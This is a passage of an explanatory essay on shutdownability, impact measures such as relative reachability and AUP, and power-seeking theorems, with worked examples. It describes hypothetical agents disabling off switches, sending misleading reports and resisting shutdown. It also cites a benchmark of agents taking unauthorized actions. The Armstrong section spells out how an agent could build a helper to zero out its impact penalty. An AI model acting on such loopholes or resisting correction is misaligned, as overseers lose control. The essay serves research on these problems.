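Thornley himself proposes dropping completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a *preferential gap* between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A slight improvement to one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3, adding a fact to the long life makes it prefer the long life. If it has a gap, it may still have no preference. The fact-discovering agent could then prefer more facts to fewer within each length of life and have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. The Second Theorem no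 longer applies, and the agent can still tell good work from bad.

Savage's theorem requires a complete preference ranking, but it is doubtful that rationality does, so completeness is a natural condition to question. For an artificial agent, the relevant question is whether it can do useful work without complete preferences, not whether it ought to have them.

Dropping the condition doesn't by itself make an agent safe. An agent that has no preference between leaving the button alone and disabling it might do either, so it also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. One candidate is to reject an action if another gives better results for every possible length of life. Suppose leaving the button alone yields 5 facts whether the agent's life is short or long, and disabling it takes enough time to reduce this to 4 in both cases. The agent then leaves the button alone, even if disabling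 it would make a long life far more likely.

But this rule protects the button only if interfering with it has a downside for the agent. Like the indifferent agent, an agent with this rule would send a misleading progress report if that saved time, and would leave the stop function out of heavy machinery. Thornley partly addresses the machinery problem by noting that his stated target leaves out requirements such as repairing the button and building obedient subagents. The misleading report is a more serious problem if it also makes people less likely to press the button.

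A familiar objection to incomplete preferences is that they let others exploit the agent. Suppose it starts with a long life and 5 facts, and someone offers it a short life with 5 facts instead. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept. If it then accepts a long life with 4 facts, it ends up worse off than it started. A defender can add a rule that the agent never takes anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap and keep the short life. This prevents the loss, but the agent reliably chooses the short life over the long one because of an earlier offer, so whoever controls the offers can influence its choices about shutdown.

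Whether developers could train such an agent is a separate question. Thornley asked of each of his conditions whether a useful agent could learn to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable. He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes, and in 2024 he described the idea of training agents to violate completeness as work in progress.

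## Impact measures as definitions of a side effect

Correcting an AI system does little good if it has already done permanent damage. A factory robot with the wrong goals may break equipment before anyone reaches its shutdown button, and giving it better goals afterwards won't repair the equipment. Some researchers have therefore tried to make agents avoid large or irreversible changes. They use an *impact measure*, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, and subtract the score from the agent's reward.

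### What people mean by a side effect

Roughly, a side effect is a change an agent causes that its task didn't require and that somebody minds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of irreversible change. A robot crossing a room breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path, and a robot making an omelet breaks some eggs. Only breaking the vase is a side effect, because the first robot could have gone around it, while the second couldn't make an omelet without breaking eggs.

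Designers can't list every side effect in advance, and Alex Turner, who developed the best-known impact measure, hoped they wouldn't have to. He recalls on his website, TurnTrout, that it seemed hard to get an AI system to do exactly what people want, but easier to flag and penalize actions that are obviously a "big deal". People who disagree about how to arrange a living room can still agree that setting fire to it is a big deal. An agent with a rough description of its task and a penalty for big deals might do useful work without doing much harm. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes this aim as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction and calls formalizing it elusive.

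### Relative reachability

At every step, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent its task reward minus β · d(s; s′). Here s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to get back to the baseline. They define the reachability of a state x from s as

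R(s; x) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach x, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. But the simple penalty 1 − R(s; s′) reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase would pay nothing extra for breaking a hundred.

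*Relative reachability* fixes this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, not just the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x,

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose there are four, with reachabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 from the baseline and 0, 1, 0.9 and 0 from the current state. The losses are 1, 0, 0 and 0.9, so the penalty before weighting is 1.9/4 = 0.475. The small gain on the second state counts as zero.

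This formula does not distinguish eggs from vases. Krakovna and colleagues rely on β to do so. It has to be small enough that the reward for making an omelet outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, and large enough that the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the reward for saving a few seconds. In their experiments, they tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that worked best according to the designer's true preferences, which they hid from the agent. The tuning therefore used some information about human values.

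The measure also depends on how the modeller represents the states. Suppose a room contains a vase that is whole or broken and a lamp that the modeller records as on or off. Ignoring discounting, breaking the vase puts two of the four states out of reach, and so does jamming the lamp. If the modeller instead records 50 brightness levels, there are 100 states. Breaking the vase then puts 50 of them out of reach and jamming the lamp puts 98 out of reach, so jamming the lamp counts about twice as much as breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others.

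### Attainable utility preservation

Turner proposed that impact is a change in the ability to get what one wants. He thought earlier researchers had gone wrong by measuring change in the world itself. A bomb in a city matters because it ruins people's lives, and the same bomb would matter little in an empty desert.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, turns this idea into a penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task and penalized it for changing how well it could achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a slightly simpler version, in which the reward for taking action a in state s is

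R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the n auxiliary goals.

R is the task reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the *attainable value* of goal i, meaning the most reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and pursued only goal i afterwards.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the agent does nothing, their attainable values are 10 and 6. If it takes a certain action, they become 4 and 12. The average change is (|4 − 10| + |12 − 6|) / 2 = 6. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3 units of reward, so the action is worth taking only if it contributes more than 3 units to the agent's task.

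The two values add up to 16 either way, so a penalty on the change in their total would be zero. A penalty on losses alone, as in relative reachability, would be 3 before weighting. Turner and colleagues also count gains, so that the agent is penalized for avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, both values will fall to 0 unless it disables the switch, which would keep them at 10 and 6. Disabling the switch produces only gains, so a penalty on losses would be zero, while AUP's average change would be 8. But counting gains also penalizes the agent for improvements that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

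The auxiliary goals can be random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

The bomb matters because it affects people's abilities, but every Q in the formula describes the agent's abilities. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner wrote that measuring what humanity can attain would be complicated, and that using the agent's attainable values gave more desirable behaviour. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that designers already know what actions the agent can take, but he didn't know how to specify everything a person can do. If people can redirect the agent, what it can do is roughly what they can do with it, though a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. Turner also agreed that AUP presupposes some corrigibility.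 If nobody can redirect the agent, preserving its abilities does little for anyone else.

### Interference, offsetting and the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. The first was the agent's starting state. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can never again reach a state with the sushi intact, so this baseline penalizes the agent unless it takes the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, in which the agent stops changes that other people are making. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

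The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent is no longer penalized when the person eats the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent's task is to rescue it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*, because the agent undoes its own good result to restore the baseline. The AXRP host imagined a more extreme case, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

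To prevent this, Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent receives a penalty once, for rescuing the vase. After that, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so there is nothing to offset.

This causes trouble when the agent should undo the effects of its own actions. Suppose it opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will blow a vase over unless it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so the same rule that stops the agent from breaking the rescued vase would penalize it for closing the door.

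AXRP's host suggested two ways to tell the cases apart. The agent could respect changes made by people but not those made by the wind, or it could undo the effects of the steps it took towards its goal but keep the effects of achieving it. Turner expected both to get messy and to leave edge cases that an agent could exploit. The first also requires someone to specify whose actions deserve respect, and the second requires someone to specify the point of the task. An impact measure was supposed to work without that kind of information.

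Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment would cause a crash. If impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as having no impact.

A comparison over one step can miss delayed effects too. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it now gives an attainable value of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs forever or is turned off. Researchers address this with *rollouts*, which compare what happens if the agent waits for several steps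 after each option.

### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five gridworlds, small boards on which the agent could move in four directions or wait, for at most 20 steps per episode. Each board tested for one side effect. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 points, hidden from the agent, if it caused that side effect. The five side effects were pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The 30 auxiliary goals were random.

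| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
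| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Full AUP was the only version to pass every test, but it had a perfect model of each board for planning ahead. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable values instead of reachable states. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, which is more surprising. This suggests that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others.

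A harder test used SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environments, found that ordinary trained agents performed their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects. In the 2020 experiments by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, agents earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how much the green patterns differed from how they would have developed without the agent. No agent received a reward or penalty specifically for the green cells.

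Random goals over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number and used that number as the reward for one auxiliary goal. On the four tasks, the AUP agent caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% of the side effects that an otherwise similar agent caused without the penalty. It earned less reward than that agent on the third task but 11% more on the fourth, where new cells appeared at random.

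A cruder penalty, which applied to any cell that differed from its starting state, often did better than AUP at limiting side effects when the board was otherwise static. But the agent trained with this penalty earned less reward, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

Turner and colleagues couldn't explain all of their results. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, whereas more goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. When they made the penalty large, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same levels used for training. The experiments show that AUP can protect something the designers care about even when the reward leaves it out, but not that it would protect everything people care about. None of these agents was capable enough to search for loopholes in the penalty.

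### Armstrong's subagent objection

In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference ten years earlier, described such a loophole. In his post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Devices along the corridor would give it the power to teleport anywhere. Its one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which it can do only by teleporting, so moving closer to a device raises the attainable value of that goal and incurs a penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest device.

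But suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts. The first robot stays two moves from a device while building it, so its own attainable value doesn't change. The first robot then does nothing forever, while the second robot walks to the nearest device, becomes able to teleport and presses the blue button.

The earlier example shows how the penalty can be exactly zero. If the agent does nothing, its attainable values are 10 and 6. Suppose that gathering resources would help it with its task but raise these values to 40 and 30. The average change would be (30 + 24)/2 = 27, and the penalty deters it. So it builds a helper with two instructions. If the agent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the helper must assist or obstruct it just enough for it to achieve 10 on the first goal or 6 on the second. Otherwise, the helper gathers resources and pursues the main task without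 limit. The average change in the agent's attainable values is now

(|10 − 10| + |6 − 6|)/2 = 0.

The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, so the first instruction never restricts the helper. If the agent then does nothing, the penalty under the stepwise baseline compares inaction with inaction and stays at zero. This solution is degenerate because it allows unlimited pursuit of the task with no measured impact.

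The agent also has to avoid a penalty while building the helper. Armstrong's fuller account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, suggests assembling it without legs, programming it to wait for two turns, and attaching the legs last. Real situations would impose many more constraints, but a more capable agent would have more ways to satisfy them. The helper is less free under the plain inaction baseline, where it lets the agent have the power to do something but must still not use that power itself. A helper weakens relative reachability less, because that measure is meant to stop an agent from losing abilities, and Armstrong found that a helper doesn't let the agent hide such a loss.

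An agent can also lower AUP's penalty without a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do if it pursued some other goal, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions, for example by making itself unable to turn while walking. In the 2015 shutdown model, the agent that built the button-pressing arm exploited the correction term in a similar way.

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the formula was too simple to settle who is responsible for an effect. Whether parents are to blame when their son breaks a vase, for example, depends on many things, including his age. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that the conceptual solution was quite simple. But he accepted that Armstrong had found something important, which he called "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

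### Repairs and what they cost

Turner's main fix, in the 2020 post *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* on TurnTrout, was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. An agent usually gathers power to do its task better, so penalizing increases in its ability to do that task should remove the motive. Turner also exempted immediate reward from the penalty and penalized only increases. Finally, he divided the penalty by what the agent would lose by waiting one step, so that small gains by an already powerful agent would still count.

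The new formula no longer measures side effects. A delivery robot that knocks over a vase is no better at delivering parcels afterwards, so the formula doesn't penalize it for breaking the vase. Turner wanted this version to stop advanced agents from gaining power. He told AXRP that with such agents he would worry about power more than about vases, which is a reasonable priority.

The repair also leaves a version of Armstrong's loophole open. Suppose the helper takes N turns to build. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. The agent is then equally able to do its task whether it pauses or continues building, so no step of the construction incurs a penalty. Turner acknowledged the problem but expected to find another fix, as he had for earlier objections. At the end of the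 same series, he gave a 25% probability that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists. He was more hopeful about AUP for agents below human level, giving a 65% probability that some version solves side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, 2020) defines side effects through the tasks people may want done later. The agent gets extra reward for staying able to do those tasks, and the reward is designed to give it no incentive to interfere with changes other people make. The paper leaves open how to avoid that incentive in environments with chance events. Somebody also has to specify how likely each future task is, which the paper suggests learning from human feedback. This definition is probably more faithful than one based on random goals, but it requires some of the information about human preferences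 that impact measures were meant to do without.

### Side effects of language-model agents

By 2021 Turner had lost much of his hope that impact measures would make very powerful systems safe. He told AXRP that even with a perfect measure, developers would still have to choose how much impact to allow, and competition would push some of them to allow too much. Adding a penalty to the reward also doesn't ensure that training produces an agent that tries to avoid it.

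In October 2024, Turner thought that the field had imagined the wrong kind of AI. He had expected agents trained by reward in simulated worlds, but the systems that arrived had learned language and ordinary human concepts. A robot built on such a model would know that someone who wants a clean floor also wants the vase intact. If it broke the vase, it would probably be because it misjudged the effect of its movements. Turner wrote that the low-impact work "has not yet mattered" for advanced AI. He still thought AUP might help train agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, but added that just asking them to check might be enough.

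Side effects are still common in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorized, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7 among models with similar success rates. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the others. This fits Turner's guess that such agents mostly cause harm by getting things wrong, although the test doesn't establish why each error happened.

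This benchmark defines a side effect using a separate check, written for each task, of what the user had authorized. That is much closer to the ordinary idea than a change in attainable values, but somebody has to write another check for each new task. Newer work also still uses some of AUP's mathematics. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's penalty for departing from a cautious default action but replaces the attainable values with scores from other models or any other evaluator.

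### A formula without values

Turner started from an equation rather than a theorem. He recalls going to a library to find "the correct impact equation", staring at a whiteboard until inspiration came, and writing down the formula that became AUP.

According to the first theorem in the 2018 post, any action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve some other goal. Turner concluded that the penalty "cannot be skirted". But the theorem is easy to prove and has little content, because he took the auxiliary goals to be all computable utility functions. These include one that gives every outcome half the agent's own utility, and its attainable value must change whenever that of the agent's own goal does. The theorem doesn't give the size of the change, and it doesn't apply to a short list of goals like the one in Armstrong's example. Turner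 wrote that the theorem wasn't enough to show the measure was robust, and he listed several ways to game the penalty, including a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it whatever observations keep its attainable values constant.

By 2019, the theorems covered only whether the learning algorithm converges and the effect of rescaling the rewards. Neither result is about side effects, and the case for AUP rested mainly on the experiments, so there is little reason to think Turner chose the definition because it made a theorem provable.

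He did pass over a more faithful definition, though, when he measured the agent's abilities instead of people's. He explained that people's abilities were hard to specify and that the substitute behaved better. He also wanted a "value-agnostic" measure, meaning one that used no information about human goals, and he later called this neutrality a big part of AUP's appeal. Wanting a compact formula free of human values had much the same effect as wanting a theorem can have. It led him to leave out the difficult parts of the concept, and the counterexamples came from those parts: what the task was for, whose changes to respect and who is responsible for a helper.

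Turner told AXRP that in 2019, after these experiments, he still had no formal account of why preserving random goals should protect anything people care about. He began working through small MDPs to find out, which led him to POWER, a measure about which he could prove much more.

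## Power-seeking theorems and the meaning of power

An agent with almost any final goal will do better if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, so the delivery robot's reason to resist shutdown has little to do with parcels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that some aims are useful for so many ends that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If power is one of these aims, an AI system might resist shutdown and compete with people for resources even though nobody gave it a desire for power. Sceptics suspected that this argument projected human ambition onto machines.

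Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace the suspicion with a theorem. They broadened the paper a great deal before a conference published it in 2021, and the final version traces the tendency to symmetries in the agent's environment. They took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent starting in state s could do if its goal were to maximize the reward function R. Averaging over reward functions gives their measure:

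POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average E runs over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets the same reward at every step, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states to settle in, it picks the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of its current state is 2/3. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4.

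These numbers depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that shutdown has less POWER for *most* distributions.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues solved this by counting relabellings of a reward function, each of which assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if, for every starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour it as favour the other. They liken this to a vote among the relabellings, and they count relabellings of whole distributions over reward functions in the same way. An exact tie satisfies the definition, although they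 also give conditions under which ties never occur.

The paper's two basic results are that states with more options tend to have more POWER and that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. By its definition, state s has at least as many options as state s′ if, after swapping some state labels, the agent could do everything from s that it could do from s′. Actions are compared by what the agent could do after taking each one, and the agent must be unable to reach the states involved if it takes neither.

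Both proofs pair reward functions. If a reward function favours the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the other state. Different reward functions get different partners, so the functions that favour the state with fewer options can never outnumber those that favour the other.

Few realistic environments contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues' main result, Theorem 6.13, needs less symmetry because it concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. For such an agent, only the places where it can settle matter. If one set of these places contains a relabelled copy of another, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single place to settle, so an agent with several alternatives tends to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into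 a ghost. This result covers only immediate death, because each "game over" state records the final position of the board, and an agent may survive now and die later in a position it prefers.

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER, even though it is an average of optimal values. Suppose a robot can enter a lounge, where it can stay, or a corridor, where it can't stop but which leads to two offices. The lounge also has a door to the corridor. With random rewards, and a robot that hardly discounts the future, the lounge has a POWER of 3/4, because it gives access to three places to settle, and the corridor, which gives access to two, has 2/3. But the robot should go to the lounge only if the lounge is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it would waste a step on the way to an office. The theorems are therefore not true simply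 by definition, and Turner and colleagues warn readers to be careful when using POWER to predict behaviour.

### A standby light with eight colours

Suppose a robot has to choose between three permanent states: switched off, working in room A, and working in room B. Their rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, count such orderings in an example with a ghost, a cherry and an apple.

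| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room B |

Four of the six relabellings favour avoiding shutdown.

Now suppose the designers add a standby light and let the robot choose which of eight colours it shows while the robot is off. There are now ten end states, and the robot is off in eight. The highest reward falls on each state equally often, so the robot chooses to be off in 80% of relabellings. If the modeller doesn't record the colour, there are three end states again and the figure drops back to a third. This is representation dependence, since the robot and the room are the same in both descriptions.

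Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds an objection on this feature. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by building one. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much like each other and like being off. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number. Thorstad calls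 this the problem of *threat durability*, because a threat matters less if developers can easily remove it.

A partial reply is that an agent in Dreamland can choose what happens next and one that is switched off can't, so Dreamland isn't just shutdown under another description. The theorems count things the agent can bring about, which is less arbitrary than counting states. But a choice matters to an agent only if its goals distinguish between the results. The count relies on the assumption that an agent is as likely to have a preference between a red light and a blue one as between being off and working, and nothing in the mathematics supports that assumption.

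Before the paper's publication, Turner had a long forum exchange with a reader who doubted the result for a similar reason. The reader pointed out that one can add a log of the agent's past actions to the description of any environment. The log affects nothing else, but every sequence of actions now leads to a different state. If rewards are independent across these states, they all have equal POWER.

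Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons on each of three turns. Pressing red on the first turn switches it off, and every other sequence of presses has a different result. The robot is then off in one end state and on in four, so four fifths of relabellings favour staying on. An MDP formally gives even a switched-off robot actions to choose from, though they do nothing. If the state includes a log of these empty choices, there are four end states on each side and the preference for staying on disappears.

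Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals defined over the enlarged states, but answered that the goals people would want to give an agent are far more structured than most of these. A reward function from the original model ignores the log, so adding a log doesn't change the behaviour it favours. The reader asked why the log should be special, since a security camera in the room would also record the robot's actions, and a camera is an ordinary part of the world. Both thought it might help to give more weight to reward functions with short descriptions. Turner's answer is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a judgement about which differences in the world a goal is likely to be about. The modeller makes that judgement when choosing the states, before the proof begins.

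### Random goals without MDPs

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality implies for a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we know nothing about her goals. He separates the claim that power would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his own ends, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He adds that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is always worth having, just as free birthday candles are.

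Gallow models Sia's desires as a random draw that favours no possible world over any other. She is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. With three or more acts, and normally distributed desires, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An act with one certain result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of his illustrations, the chances of her choosing each of the three available acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

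Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The second bias is easy to miss if one compares only two plans at a time. Suppose Sia has ten plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with acquiring better technology. She will probably start by acquiring technology. But plans that open up many choices also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow wrote in a forum discussion that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

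Gallow's results assume what he calls a grand world, where each outcome is described in enough detail to reveal which act led to it. This has much the same effect as the action log. Gallow thinks the assumption is right for real agents, because an agent that loves calculating digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to disempower humanity. He notes that Turner and colleagues assume the opposite.

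Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the power-seeking claim. He replaces MDPs with finite decision trees, allows any utility function over the final outcomes, and measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, and almost certain to choose it if it extends the agent's possibilities in every direction. Tarsney concedes that these results are elementary and that real choices usually close some options while opening others.

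He then proves that such comparisons can't be extended to every pair of positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, expects 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. We can't say which position an agent with unknown goals will probably choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

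POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone chooses a distribution of reward functions, and the ranking depends on that choice. If a theorist chooses the distribution for convenience, the definition can drift from what people mean by power. Counting relabellings avoids committing to a single distribution, but it still requires the environment to have the right symmetries.

Tarsney makes an important exception for nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power attracts most agents unless they already expect a very good result or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Instrumental convergence is therefore more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power, and less predictive if they have many rivals and risk a lot by seeking it.

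### POWER and power over people

The public worries that AI systems will take power away from humans. An MDP contains only one agent, and humans appear in it, if at all, as part of what determines the next state. Like Turner's AUP penalty, POWER depends on what the agent can do, not on what happens to anyone else's abilities.

An agent can have power in this sense without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. That seems right, but it requires an argument about the other agents that is not part of the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but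 wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER disempowers anyone.

Thorstad makes this point in an objection he calls *premise shifting*. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues argue instead that agents avoid being shut down. Thorstad thinks this argument belongs at a later stage, to explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system already trying to disempower them. An agent may seek POWER because it wants to help humanity or save the whales.

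One could try to fill the gap by arguing that an agent has to seize resources to keep its options open. Thorstad replies that disempowering people might also close off options, because the agent could have fewer others to interact with. An agent can also value options without valuing them above everything else. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

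He is right that the theorems don't establish the claim about catastrophe. But shutdown avoidance matters apart from catastrophe, because an agent that resists correction is a problem for its developers even if it has no intention of harming humanity. The theorems bear more directly on corrigibility than on human extinction, although people cite them more often in debates about extinction.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

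POWER assumes that the agent would find the best policy for every goal. By this standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues raise this problem and suggest a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. Suppose a robot could reach five end states but has only discovered how to reach three. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and only long-run reward counts, the robot's POWER is 5/6 by the original definition and 3/4 by the revised one.

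The theorems still describe agents that choose optimally in small, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality by considering any procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable parameters, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its parameters lead it to choose from the first set, rearranging those parameters would make it choose from the second. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same parameters twice, then at least n times as many parameter settings lead it to choose from the second set as from the first.

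In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because the reward for death can be swapped with the reward for either fruit. A retargetable procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable, though a rule that always chooses death is not.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored so badly that it never left the first room, so none of the rewards they considered could have sent it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can find its way through the level and so can learn to pursue many different combinations of treasure. Developers want systems they can direct to many different tasks, which is a plausible reason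 to expect the systems they build to be retargetable. Retargetability is a much weaker assumption than optimality.

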